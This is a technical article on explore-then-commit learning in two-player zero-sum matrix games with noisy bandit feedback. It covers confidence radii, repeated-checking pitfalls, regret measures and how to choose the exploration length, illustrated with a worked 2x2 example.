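# Explore-then-commit in repeated matrix games: confidence bounds and when exploration can stop

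## The problem: playing a game whose payoffs must be learned

A matrix game is the simplest model of two parties in direct conflict. One player picks a row of a table while the other simultaneously picks a column, and the entry at their intersection is the amount the column player pays the row player. When the payoffs are unknown, the players have to learn the table by playing, and the payoffs during learning count toward the total. In explore-then-commit, the simplest approach, the players try every combination of actions often enough to estimate the table, then find the equilibrium of the estimated table and play it until the game ends.

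Computer security is a typical example. An attacker picks a way into a system, a defender picks a countermeasure, and at first neither knows how likely detection is for each combination. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) introduced the setting, in which the payoff table is fixed but unknown and players see only each other's actions and a noisy payoff. The paper lists computer security among the applications.

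### The game and what the players see

The row player has m actions and the column player has n. When they choose the action pair (i, j), meaning row i and column j, the column player pays the row player an expected amount A(i, j), which is an entry of the payoff matrix A. The row player tries to maximise this amount and the column player tries to minimise it. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss.

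In round t the players choose a pair $(i_t, j_t)$ and both observe

$$X_t = A(i_t, j_t) + \xi_t .$$

The noise $\xi_t$ has mean zero and is independent across rounds. It is also σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda \xi_t}] \le e^{\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}$ for every number λ. Roughly, large deviations are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Akash and Gajane (2026), in *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback*, note that payoffs between 0 and 1 always satisfy this condition with σ at most 1/2. The round reveals nothing directly about the other mn − 1 entries. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, where a gambler sees only the result of the lever he pulled.

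Take a game with two actions on each side, noise parameter σ = 1/2, and a horizon (the total number of rounds) of T = 100,000:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One can read each entry as the probability that the row player wins a point from the column player in that round, so every outcome is 1 or 0. Playing each pair once gives little information about the entries, because the pairs (1,1) and (2,1) give the same result half the time, and one time in ten the worse pair gives 1 and the better pair gives 0.

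### Value and equilibrium

Suppose for a moment that both players know A. Either may randomise. A mixed strategy p gives the row player a probability for each row, q does the same for the columns, and the expected payoff is $p^\top A q$. The value of the game is

$$v = \max_p \min_q \, p^\top A q = \min_q \max_p \, p^\top A q .$$

This is the most that the row player can guarantee per round whatever the opponent does. By von Neumann's minimax theorem it is also the least to which the column player can hold the row player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(p^*, q^*)$ from which neither player gains by moving alone:

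$$p^\top A q^* \;\le\; p^{*\top} A q^* \;\le\; p^{*\top} A q \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

Some games have a pure equilibrium, or saddle point, which is an entry $(i^*, j^*)$ that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. In the example game it is entry (1,1), with payoff 0.5. The row player would get only 0.2 by switching rows, and the column player would concede 0.8 by switching columns, so neither switches. No other entry is a saddle point, because 0.8 is not the smallest in its row, 0.2 is not the largest in its column, and 0.6 fails both conditions. The value of the game is therefore 0.5.

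Many games have no saddle point. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, use a matrix with 2/3 and 1/3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In equilibrium, each player puts probability 1/3 on the first action and 2/3 on the second, and the row player expects 2/9 against either column. This equilibrium is mixed, and its support, the set of actions with positive probability, contains both actions. A mixed equilibrium is harder to learn than a saddle point because errors in the estimated payoffs can shift the equilibrium probabilities.

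A game with two rows and two columns has a unique, mixed equilibrium exactly when both entries on one diagonal exceed both entries on the other (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023, *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*). In the example game, 0.5 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the condition fails and the equilibrium is pure.

### Why this is not a search for the best slot machine

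The standard problem of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines with unknown average payouts. A matrix game with a single column is the same problem. With a second column, finding the highest average is no longer enough, because an opponent chooses the column to keep the learner's payoff low. In the example matrix, a learner looking for the highest average would settle on row 1 because the largest entry is the 0.8 at (1,2). Once the column player noticed that column 1 gives the learner only 0.5 in that row, they would switch to it.

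A learner must get two comparisons right to identify (1,1) as the saddle point. The payoff at (1,1) must be larger than the payoff at (2,1), which it is by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and smaller than the payoff at (1,2), which it is by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. These two gaps matter most here. If noise reverses only the first comparison, the estimated saddle point moves to (2,1), and if noise reverses only the second, it moves to (1,2).

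The smallest difference between adjacent entries is 0.2, between 0.8 and 0.6 in column 2. (The fourth difference, between 0.2 and 0.6 in row 2, is 0.4.) If the estimates reverse only the order of 0.8 and 0.6, (1,1) is still the saddle point of the estimated matrix. If they also put (1,1) above (1,2), the estimated matrix has no saddle point and passes the test for a mixed equilibrium. A learner must therefore resolve differences of 0.2 to order every adjacent pair, but only 0.3 to confirm that (1,1) is the saddle point.

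*Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) builds on a lower bound by Zhou and colleagues for the number of samples that any reliable method needs. The bound grows in proportion to the sum of 1/gap² over the other entries in the equilibrium's row and column. For the example game this sum is 1/0.3² + 1/0.3² ≈ 22, and it does not include the entry at (2,2).

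The game also differs from slot machines because a gambler can pull any lever, while the row player controls only half of each pair. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff point out in their work on Nash regret that in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who never plays rock prevents the row player from observing the rock column. (The row player can then win 1/3 of a point per round on average by playing rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.) In the example game, the problem arises even when the opponent plays well, because column 1 gives the column player a smaller loss against both rows. If the column player chooses it every round, the row player never sees 0.8 or 0.6, and so can't check that 0.5 is the smallest entry in its row.

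### Two ways to keep score

Regret measures how much payoff a player loses by not knowing the game. Two versions are in use, and one can be positive while the other is negative.

Nash regret compares the row player's total with the value of the game:

$$R^{\text{Nash}}_T = T v - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(i_t, j_t)\Big].$$

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, explains that Nash regret matters because a small Nash regret means the learner earned close to the value of the game throughout, whatever strategy the opponent followed. Nash regret becomes negative when the opponent plays badly enough.

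External regret compares a player with the best single action in hindsight, holding the opponent's actual play fixed. For the row player it is

$$R^{\text{ext}}_T = \max_i \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(A(i, j_t) - A(i_t, j_t)\big)\Big],$$

and the column player's version has the signs reversed and a maximum over columns.

Suppose the players of the example game choose (2,2) for ten rounds. The row player expects to earn 6 points, and the value of the game over ten rounds is 5, so the Nash regret is −1. The row player would have expected 8 points from playing row 1 against the same column choices, so the row player's external regret is 2. The column player expects to lose 6 points and would have expected to lose only 2 by playing column 1, so the column player's external regret is 4.

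The row player's Nash regret never exceeds the external regret, because an equilibrium strategy would have earned at least v per round whatever the opponent played, and the best fixed action does at least as well as that strategy. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff argue that Nash regret also describes the players' incentives better. They show that in rock-paper-scissors a column player can force the row player's external regret to grow like √T, but a column player who does so loses an amount proportional to T. The row player can therefore have high external regret while winning by a wide margin.

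External regret is useful in its own right because, in a zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium if both regrets grow more slowly than T. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) recall the reason in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*: the sum of the two players' external regrets, divided by T, equals the duality gap of their average strategies. The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best reply, and it is zero only at equilibrium.

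For the four pairs of the example game the amounts per round are these:

| Pair | Expected payoff | Value minus payoff | Row player's gain from switching | Column player's gain from switching | Both gains added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (2,1) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (2,2) | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| One play of each | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

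The bottom row shows how Nash regret can mislead someone designing an exploration phase. Playing all four pairs once gives the row player a Nash regret of −0.1, so the row player gains from exploring, but the column player loses the same amount. The last column counts a misplay by either player as a loss, so it is the safer guide when one designer is responsible for both players.

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, multiply the last column by the number of times the players use each pair and treat the total as the players' combined external regret. This is correct in the example game, because row 1 is the best reply to both columns and column 1 is the best reply to both rows. In other games the total can be larger than the combined regret. If the players use each of the nine pairs in rock-paper-scissors once, both have zero external regret,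 because no fixed action would have done better, but the gains from switching add up to 18. Abe, Ariu and Wang (2026), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, call this total the cumulative duality gap and note that it is an upper bound on the sum of the two external regrets. A guarantee on the gap is therefore stronger than one on the combined regret.

### Two phases and two costs

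Explore-then-commit comes from the slot-machine problem. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) illustrates it with a company that shows two website layouts to equal numbers of visitors for a while, then keeps the more profitable one for the rest of the month. The paper describes any such strategy by a sampling rule (what to try next), a stopping rule (when to end the trial) and a decision rule (what to keep).

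Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis applied the method to matrix games. In their basic version, the players try each of the mn action pairs k times and estimate each entry of the payoff matrix by that pair's average payoff. For the remaining T − mnk rounds, both players play the pure equilibrium of the estimated matrix and ignore any further payoffs.

Write d(i, j) for the loss per round at a pair, taken from whichever column of the table one has chosen as the measure. The expected total loss then splits exactly in two:

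$$k \sum_{i,j} d(i,j) \;+\; (T - mnk) \sum_{i,j} d(i,j)\, \Pr[\text{the players commit to } (i,j)] .$$

The first term is the loss from the rounds that the players spend on bad pairs while exploring. This loss is certain and grows in proportion to k. The second term is the loss from committing to the wrong pair, which is unlikely but very large because the players repeat the mistake in every remaining round.

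Measured by the sum of both players' gains, the players lose 1.2 each time they explore every pair once in the example game. With k = 10, they lose 12 over the forty rounds of exploration, but if those rounds leave even a 5 per cent chance of committing to (2,1), the expected loss from that mistake is about 0.05 × 0.3 × 100,000 = 1,500. With k = 1,000, they lose 1,200 while exploring, and a mistake is very unlikely. With k = 25,000, exploration takes up the whole horizon and they lose 30,000, the same as if they had committed to (2,1) in the first round without any data. A sensible k is well below 1,000, and finding it requires knowing how fast the probability of a mistake falls as the number of samples grows.

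### One schedule for both players

All of this supposes that every pair of actions can be played k times, which no single player can arrange. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis assume central control over both players, and most analyses of explore-then-commit in games make an equivalent assumption. Akash and Gajane call this "a strong protocol assumption"; their column player follows instructions during exploration and becomes a fully informed adversary afterwards. Other methods need less control. In Ito and colleagues' method, each player runs a separate learning algorithm using only its own payoffs and need not know that an opponent exists. Zhang's learner controls only the rows.

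The assumption is reasonable when one party runs both sides, as in a simulator or in self-play, where a program plays against itself. It is doubtful between real adversaries. In the example game, the column player has a reason to refuse the exploration schedule, since that player would lose 0.525 per round on average by following it but never more than 0.5 by playing column 1 every round.

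## Building confidence radii from sample counts

The amount of exploration needed to make a wrong commitment unlikely depends on how quickly the average payoff approaches the true payoff. After N(i, j) plays of the action pair (i, j), the players have an average payoff Â(i, j) and a confidence radius r(i, j). The true payoff A(i, j) lies within r(i, j) of the average, except with a small probability that the designer chooses beforehand. The usual derivation starts with one average after a fixed number of plays, then extends the guarantee to every entry of the matrix, and finally to every time the players might check the data.

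### One average after a fixed number of plays

Suppose the players decide in advance to play a pair exactly N times. The error of the average is then the mean of N independent noise terms. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be many times larger than its mean. Applying it to the exponential of the summed noise, and then using the sub-Gaussian condition, gives for any λ > 0

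$$\Pr[\hat A - A \ge r] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda N r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\xi_1+\dots+\xi_N)}\big] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda N r + N\sigma^2\lambda^2/2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = r/σ², where it equals $e^{-Nr^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the average misses by r or more with probability at most $2e^{-Nr^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives

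$$r = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

In the example game, 0.15 is a natural target for the radius. It is half of the 0.3 gaps at the saddle point, so two intervals with this radius around the true payoffs just touch. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, a single entry reaches this radius after 118 plays.

### Every entry at once

An equilibrium depends on several entries, so all the intervals must contain their true values at once. If each of the mn intervals misses with probability at most δ/(mn), the probability that at least one misses is at most the sum of these probabilities, δ. This union bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. Using δ/(mn) in place of δ changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2mn/δ), so the example game now needs 149 plays of each pair.

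In their work on sample complexity, Maiti and colleagues take σ = 1 and play each pair 8 ln(2mn/δ)/ε² times, which makes every radius ε/2. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, neither player can then gain more than ε in the true game by leaving the equilibrium of the estimated matrix. The bound is ε because the gain is the difference between two expected payoffs, each estimated to within ε/2. The result also covers mixed equilibria, but the players must fix the number of plays before they start.

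### Why checking after every round breaks the guarantee

Most designers would prefer to stop exploring as soon as the estimates look clearly separated. The number of plays then depends on the data, and exploration tends to stop when noise has exaggerated the gap between the estimates.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considered two equally good treatments and a test that, used once, wrongly finds a difference 5 per cent of the time. If investigators repeat the test as patients accumulate, the chance of at least one false finding is 8 per cent with two tests, 19 per cent with ten, 37 per cent with a hundred and 53 per cent with a thousand. With unlimited testing, a false finding is certain. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a hundred tests and got 37.6 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for a method designed for repeated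 checking.

*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reproduces the dashboard of a commercial service for comparing versions of a web page. The two versions were identical, yet the reported confidence that one was better rose above 95 per cent during the trial, so anyone watching the dashboard could have stopped then and announced a winner.

At δ = 0.05, the radius for a fixed count is about 2.7 standard errors wide, compared with 1.96 in Pocock's test. The extra width only delays the failure. By the law of the iterated logarithm, when the noise has standard deviation σ, the error of an average keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln N) in units of σ/√N. That quantity grows without limit, though very slowly, so the error eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of σ/√N.

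### Covering every possible count

A simple way to restore the guarantee is to apply the union bound again, this time over counts. Imagine that someone wrote out a list of T outcomes for each pair before the game began, and that the k-th play of a pair reveals the k-th outcome on its list. Nothing the players do changes the lists. For each k from 1 to T, the average of the first k outcomes is therefore an average over a fixed count, and the tail bound applies to it. There are mnT such averages. If each may miss with probability δ/(mnT), the radius becomes

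$$r(i,j) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2mnT/\delta)}{N(i,j)}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval now contains its true payoff in every round. The players can choose pairs by any rule based on past outcomes and stop for any reason, including that the estimates look good. Statisticians call this property anytime validity, and they call a sequence of intervals with it a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that covering the truth at all times with probability 1 − δ is equivalent to covering it with that probability at the stopping time of every stopping rule.

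Versions of this radius are common in work on unknown games. In their study of Nash regret, Maiti and colleagues analyse an algorithm with radius √(2 ln(2T²mn)/N), the formula above with σ = 1 and δ = 1/T. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) takes the same union bound over action pairs and time points.

In the example game, the logarithm is ln(2 × 4 × 100,000/0.01) ≈ 18.2, and the radius is about 3.02/√N. The radius falls to 0.15 at 405 plays of each pair, or 1,620 rounds in all. This is 256 more plays per pair than the 149 needed when the count is fixed in advance, because the learner can check the results after every round.

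The number of plays needed depends much more on the target radius than on anything inside the logarithm. Halving the radius to 0.075 quadruples the count to about 1,618 plays per pair. Dividing δ by ten adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the logarithm, which raises the count from 405 to 456, about 13 per cent. Multiplying the horizon by ten has the same effect. A game with ten actions on each side would need only 476 plays per pair, but it has 100 pairs, so it would need 47,600 rounds.

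A designer can also shrink the radius by having the players check less often, because T in the formula is the number of counts at which they might check each entry. Suppose they rotate through the pairs evenly and check only when the counts reach a power of two. In the example, they then check at most 15 times (at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 16,384), the logarithm drops to 9.4, and the radius at 256 plays is 0.135. This schedule reaches the target at 256 plays instead of 405, but it can also waste samples, because players who narrowly miss the target at 256 have to continue to 512.

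### Narrower radii for continuous checking

The union over counts is wasteful because it treats the average after 400 plays and the average after 401 as separate chances to fail, although they share 400 outcomes. Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues (2013), in *lil' UCB*, avoid most of this waste by dividing the counts into blocks, each longer than the last by a factor 1 + ε. A union bound controls the error at the block boundaries. Within a block, Hoeffding's maximal inequality limits how far the sum of the noise can move before the next boundary. The number of blocks up to N grows only like ln N, so its contribution inside the radius is ln ln N, and the horizon T drops out altogether. For one entry the radius is

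$$\sigma(1+\sqrt{\varepsilon})\sqrt{\frac{2(1+\varepsilon)}{N}\ln\frac{\ln((1+\varepsilon)N)}{\omega}},$$

where the designer chooses ω to set the failure probability: errors in one direction ever exceed the radius with probability at most $\frac{2+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\big(\frac{\omega}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}\big)^{1+\varepsilon}$.

Howard and colleagues use similar blocks but fit a straight-line limit on the sum within each one. Joining the lines smoothly, which they call stitching, gives the radius

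$$1.7\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2N) + 0.72\ln(10.4/\alpha)}{N}}$$

for one entry that may miss with probability α. They recommend this formula only when a simple closed form is essential. In practice they prefer a mixture radius, which comes from averaging over many values of the λ in the tail bound instead of choosing one:

$$\frac{\sigma}{N}\sqrt{(N+\rho)\ln\frac{N+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}}.$$

The designer picks the constant ρ before seeing any data, and ρ determines the count at which the radius is tightest relative to σ/√N. The table applies all of these formulas to the example game, with δ = 0.01 split equally among the four entries (α = 0.0025), ε = 0.01, and ρ = 20.4, which tunes the mixture for 300 plays.

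| Radius | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Plays per pair to reach 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count, one look | 0.183 | 0.058 | 0.018 | 149 |
| Union over all counts up to T | 0.302 | 0.095 | 0.030 | 405 |
| Iterated logarithm, Jamieson and colleagues | 0.332 | 0.106 | 0.034 | 498 |
| Iterated logarithm, stitched, Howard and colleagues | 0.235 | 0.076 | 0.024 | 252 |
| Mixture, Howard and colleagues | 0.204 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 177 |

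The mixture radius allows the data to be checked after every round and requires only 28 more plays per pair than a single check. The oldest iterated-logarithm radius is wider here than the plain union bound because its constants are large and the horizon T is modest. At around a thousand plays, it becomes narrower only when T exceeds about 7 million rounds.

The mixture radius shrinks like √(ln N/N), which is slower in the long run than the stitched radius's √(ln ln N/N), but in this game the stitched radius becomes smaller only after about 16 million plays of one pair. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) notes more generally that iterated-logarithm bounds tend to be looser at practical sample sizes. Guessing ρ too low does little harm. At a 5 per cent error rate, Howard and colleagues calculate that the mixture radius is about 3.0 standard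 errors at the count it is tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that count.

No method can do much better in the long run. Jamieson and colleagues explain that, for σ = 1, a test whose thresholds stay below √(2 ln ln N/N) errs with probability approaching one half as the gap shrinks.

A game with a known horizon does not need confidence intervals that hold forever. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) gives intervals that hold simultaneously at every sample count from a starting count to a chosen multiple of it. In one version, the radius is a constant times the estimated standard deviation divided by √N. When the range is a single count, this is the standard normal-approximation interval. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large starting count, which may be good enough for tuning a simulator but not for proving an error rate.

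### Entries with different counts

Each entry has its own count and therefore its own radius. If the intervals for two entries contain their true payoffs and one average exceeds the other by more than the sum of the radii, r(i, j) + r(i′, j′), the true payoffs must be in the same order as the averages. The equilibrium test consists of such comparisons.

Unbalanced sampling makes comparisons harder. Suppose the players of the example game spend 1,000 rounds on the pairs (1,1) and (2,1), whose payoffs differ by 0.3. With 500 plays each, the union radii are 0.135 and add up to 0.27, which is small enough to separate the payoffs if the averages are accurate. With 800 plays of (1,1) and 200 of (2,1), the radii are 0.107 and 0.213, and their sum of 0.32 is too large to separate them. Even if the players knew the payoff at (1,1) exactly, they would need 102 plays of (2,1). This matters when an opponent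 controls the columns, because extra data on one entry cannot replace missing data on another.

An entry that the players have never tried has no average, and the formula divides by zero. The learner in O'Donoghue and colleagues' work cannot force an opponent to play every column, so they set the missing average to zero and keep the radius at least 1. Since their payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the upper end of the interval is still a valid bound.

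Adding two radii is safe but conservative, because it allows for the two averages being at opposite ends of their intervals. When the players sample two pairs equally often, they can instead treat the difference between the k-th outcomes as a single noisy observation, as Jamieson and colleagues do to explain the two-machine problem. Each difference has noise parameter √2 σ, so the radius for the average difference is √2 r instead of 2r. Using this radius for the four row and column comparisons in the example game cuts the requirement from 405 plays per pair to 203. With unequal counts, the union bound would have to cover every combination of two counts, which would reduce the saving.

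### When σ is unknown

If every payoff lies in a known range of width w, then σ = w/2 is always safe, but it can be far too cautious when outcomes vary little. For example, if an attack in a security game succeeds one time in a hundred and payoffs are 0 or 1, the standard deviation of the payoff is about 0.1, while w/2 is 0.5.

Replacing σ in the formula with the observed standard deviation can make the intervals too narrow. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, this happened for an event with probability 0.01, and the false-positive rate exceeded its limit. A long run without a success makes the estimated variance tiny just when the average is misleading. Their empirical-Bernstein radius uses the observed squared deviations but adds a term that shrinks like 1/N to cover the error in the variance estimate. It requires a known range for the payoffs.

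Whether the adaptive radius is smaller than the stitched one depends on the payoff. For a single entry at 95 per cent confidence, the closed-form adaptive radius is about 0.006 after 10,000 plays of the one-in-a-hundred attack, while the stitched radius with σ = 1/2 is 0.021. For the payoff of 0.5 at (1,1), where the true standard deviation is 1/2, the adaptive radius after 405 plays is 0.145 and the stitched radius is 0.101. Since the payoffs in the example game lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the designer does better to keep σ = 1/2.

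Normally distributed payoffs with unknown variance have no known range to use in the radius. *Dealing with Unknown Variances in Best-Arm Identification* (2022) compares two remedies. One uses quantiles of the Student distribution, the textbook correction for an estimated variance, with a union bound over time. The other bounds the mean and the variance separately, with limits that hold at all times. The Student version probably grows faster than necessary with both time and ln(1/δ). Some assumption about the noise is always needed, because without a limit on extreme outcomes no finite sample can rule out a rare and enormous payoff.

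### Correlated noise and drifting payoffs

Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis assume that payoffs from the same pair are independent and identically distributed. The radius is still valid if each outcome, conditional on the past, has mean A(i, j) and sub-Gaussian noise, because the proof of the tail bound can take the expectation of the exponentials one noise term at a time, each given everything that came before. Zhang uses a condition of this type, which allows both the noise and the opponent's actions to depend on the history of the game.

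The guarantee fails when past noise predicts future noise. In an extreme case, a disturbance might make every outcome of a pair repeat ten times before a new one is drawn. After 405 plays the players would have only about 40 independent observations, so the correct radius would be about 0.47 instead of the 0.15 the formula gives. More data from the same disturbance does not help, so the designer should count disturbances instead of plays.

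Drift can bias the measured gaps between payoffs, and the confidence radii do not reflect this error. Suppose all four payoffs of the example game rise by 0.0001 per round, and the players explore in blocks of 405 plays, first (1,1), then (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). They sample (2,1) an average of 810 rounds after (1,1), so the measured gap between the two shrinks from 0.3 to about 0.22. If the players instead rotate through the pairs, the bias is only 0.0002, because the drift affects all four averages almost equally. Rotation also cancels most of any other slow disturbance that shifts every payoff together.

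Rotation does not help if individual payoffs change relative to each other. Howard and colleagues prove that their intervals still cover the average of the conditional means so far when the mean is not constant, but a player about to commit needs to know the current payoff. If the payoff at (1,1) is 0.5 for 2,000 plays and 0.1 for the next 2,000, the average is about 0.3 with a radius of 0.05, so the interval contains neither payoff.

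This kind of failure can at least be detected. If an entry's payoff is constant, all its intervals should share a common point, except with probability δ. Here the interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.57 after 2,000 plays and from about 0.25 to 0.35 after 4,000, so the two do not overlap. A procedure can check for this by tracking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each entry. If the first exceeds the second, the procedure should treat the older data as out of date.

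## Fixing the length of exploration in advance

In the basic version of explore-then-commit, the designer chooses k, the number of times the players try each action pair, before the game starts. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis analyse this procedure for games with exactly one pure equilibrium. The players look at the data only once, so the designer doesn't need confidence intervals that hold at every count.

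### From clinical trials to games

The name "explore-then-commit" comes from *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015), which was motivated by clinical trials. Doctors treat patients in groups, and the results from one group can influence only the groups after it. In the scheme Perchet and colleagues propose, doctors split each group except the last evenly between two treatments and then run a statistical test. Once a test shows that one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If no test has picked a winner by the last group, that whole group gets the treatment with the higher average so far, a step Perchet and colleagues call "go for broke". Experimenting on the last group would be pointless because no later patients could benefit from the results.

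With only two groups, there is no intermediate test, so the scheme reduces to equal sampling followed by a commitment. The matrix-game version replaces the two treatments with mn action pairs and the highest average with a saddle point. Unlike a highest average, a saddle point does not always exist in a matrix of averages, and the procedure does not specify what to do when there is none.

### The chance of committing to the wrong pair

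Let (i, j) be a pair that is not the equilibrium, i₁ the row player's best reply to column j, and j₁ the column player's best reply to row i. The row player could gain $g_{\text{row}} = A(i_1, j) - A(i, j)$ by switching to i₁, and the column player could gain $g_{\text{col}} = A(i, j) - A(i, j_1)$ by switching to j₁. The gap Δ is the sum of these two gains.

The players commit to (i, j) only if noise hides both gains, so that

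$$\hat A(i_1, j) \le \hat A(i, j) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat A(i, j) \le \hat A(i, j_1).$$

Each average has noise parameter σ/√k, so the difference between two independent averages has noise parameter σ√(2/k). By the tail bound for sub-Gaussian noise, the first inequality holds with probability at most $e^{-k g_{\text{row}}^2/(4\sigma^2)}$ and the second with probability at most $e^{-k g_{\text{col}}^2/(4\sigma^2)}$. Both must hold, so the smaller of the two limits applies. The larger gain is at least Δ/2, which gives the bound that Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis publish:

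$$\Pr[\text{commit to } (i,j)] \;\le\; e^{-k\Delta^2/(16\sigma^2)}.$$

Replacing the larger gain by Δ/2 wastes a lot when one gain is zero, as it is at (1,2) and (2,1). A shorter argument, which is not in their paper, avoids the waste. The two inequalities form a chain, and leaving out its middle term gives $\hat A(i_1, j) \le \hat A(i, j_1)$. The true payoffs are in the opposite order and differ by

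$$A(i_1, j) - A(i, j_1) = g_{\text{row}} + g_{\text{col}} = \Delta.$$

These are two different entries of the matrix, so their averages are independent, and a single use of the tail bound gives

$$\Pr[\text{commit to } (i,j)] \;\le\; e^{-k\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}.$$

The exponent is four times as large, so the same guarantee needs a quarter of the samples. If one gain is zero, the chain has two entries instead of three and the argument still works. With normal noise and two equal gains, no larger exponent is possible, because the outer averages are most likely to cross by meeting halfway, where the middle entry already is.

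Suppose payoffs in the example game are 0 or 1. After ten plays of each pair, the exact chance that (2,1) has an average at least as high as (1,1) is 0.109, while the sharper bound is 0.41 and the published one is 0.80. After forty plays of each pair, the chance is roughly 0.003, the sharper bound is 0.027 and the published one is 0.41.

### The best k for a known gap

Consider a game with one column and two rows, where the worse row pays Δ less. Write c for the constant in the exponent, which is 16 in the published bound and 4 in the sharper one. The expected loss is at most

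$$k\Delta + T\Delta\, e^{-k\Delta^2/(c\sigma^2)}.$$

One more play of each row adds Δ to the first term and shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$k = \frac{c\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{T\Delta^2}{c\sigma^2},$$

which the designer rounds up, using k = 1 if the logarithm is negative. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis derive the formula with c = 16 and suggest using a lower limit on all the gaps when the game has more pairs.

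In the example game the smallest Δ is 0.3, σ is 1/2 and T is 100,000. The published formula gives 344 plays per pair, or 1,376 rounds of exploration, and the sharper exponent gives 102 plays per pair, or 408 rounds. The table shows the combined external regret for each choice. Each exploration sweep of the four pairs adds 1.2 to the regret, and the last two columns also include the largest expected loss from wrong commitments under each bound.

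| Plays per pair, k | Cost of exploring | Total, published bound | Total, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 61 | 19,676 | 669 |
| 102 | 122 | 6,149 | 129 |
| 204 | 245 | 849 | 245 |
| 344 | 413 | 439 | 413 |

A designer who relies on the published bound loses about 413 during exploration, whereas 102 plays per pair would keep the total loss below 129. The formula comes from a game with one column, so it is not exactly optimal here. Minimising the bounds for the full example game gives 313 and 94 plays instead of 344 and 102, but this barely changes the loss.

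Results for slot machines support the smaller number. Garivier and colleagues derive the best fixed k for two machines with normally distributed payoffs and a known gap. For a gap of 0.3 and the same noise and horizon, their formula gives 77 plays of each machine. They also prove that for σ = 1 the best k grows like 4 ln(T)/Δ², the leading term of the sharper formula. The published formula grows four times as fast.

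Exploring too little can add much more regret than exploring too much. Halving k from 102 to 51 raises the sharper regret bound from 129 to 669, while doubling k to 204 raises it only to 245. Garivier and colleagues prove more generally that if k falls short of 4 ln(T)/Δ² by a fixed fraction ε, the regret grows at least as fast as $T^\varepsilon/\sqrt{\ln T}$, whereas the best k keeps it proportional to ln T.

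### When exploration seems to pay for itself

The totals above use combined external regret, but Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis state their main guarantee for Nash regret. With $\Delta^*(i,j) = v - A(i,j)$, the value of the game minus the payoff, their bound is

$$R^{\text{Nash}}_T \le k\sum_{i,j}\Delta^*(i,j) + (T - mnk)\sum_{i,j}\Delta^*(i,j)\,e^{-k\Delta(i,j)^2/(16\sigma^2)}.$$

In the example game, the four values of Δ* add up to −0.1, so each sweep of exploration lowers the row player's Nash regret by 0.1 while adding 1.2 to the combined external regret. A designer trying to minimize Nash regret would have a reason never to commit, because exploring for all 100,000 rounds would bring it down to −2,500.

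The second term of the formula has a more serious problem, because multiplying the exponential, an upper bound on a probability, by a negative number gives a lower bound, so the inequality can fail. For the example game with k = 10, the formula gives a Nash regret of at most −4,065, so the row player would beat the value of the game by at least 4,065 points in total. But if we leave aside estimated matrices without a saddle point, the row player beats the value after exploration only when the players wrongly commit to (1,2) or (2,2). The exact probability is at most 0.11 for (1,2) and 0.003 for (2,2), so the expected surplus is at most about 3,300. Using Δ instead of Δ* in both terms fixes the bound, because Δ is never negative. The corrected formula then bounds the combined external regret.

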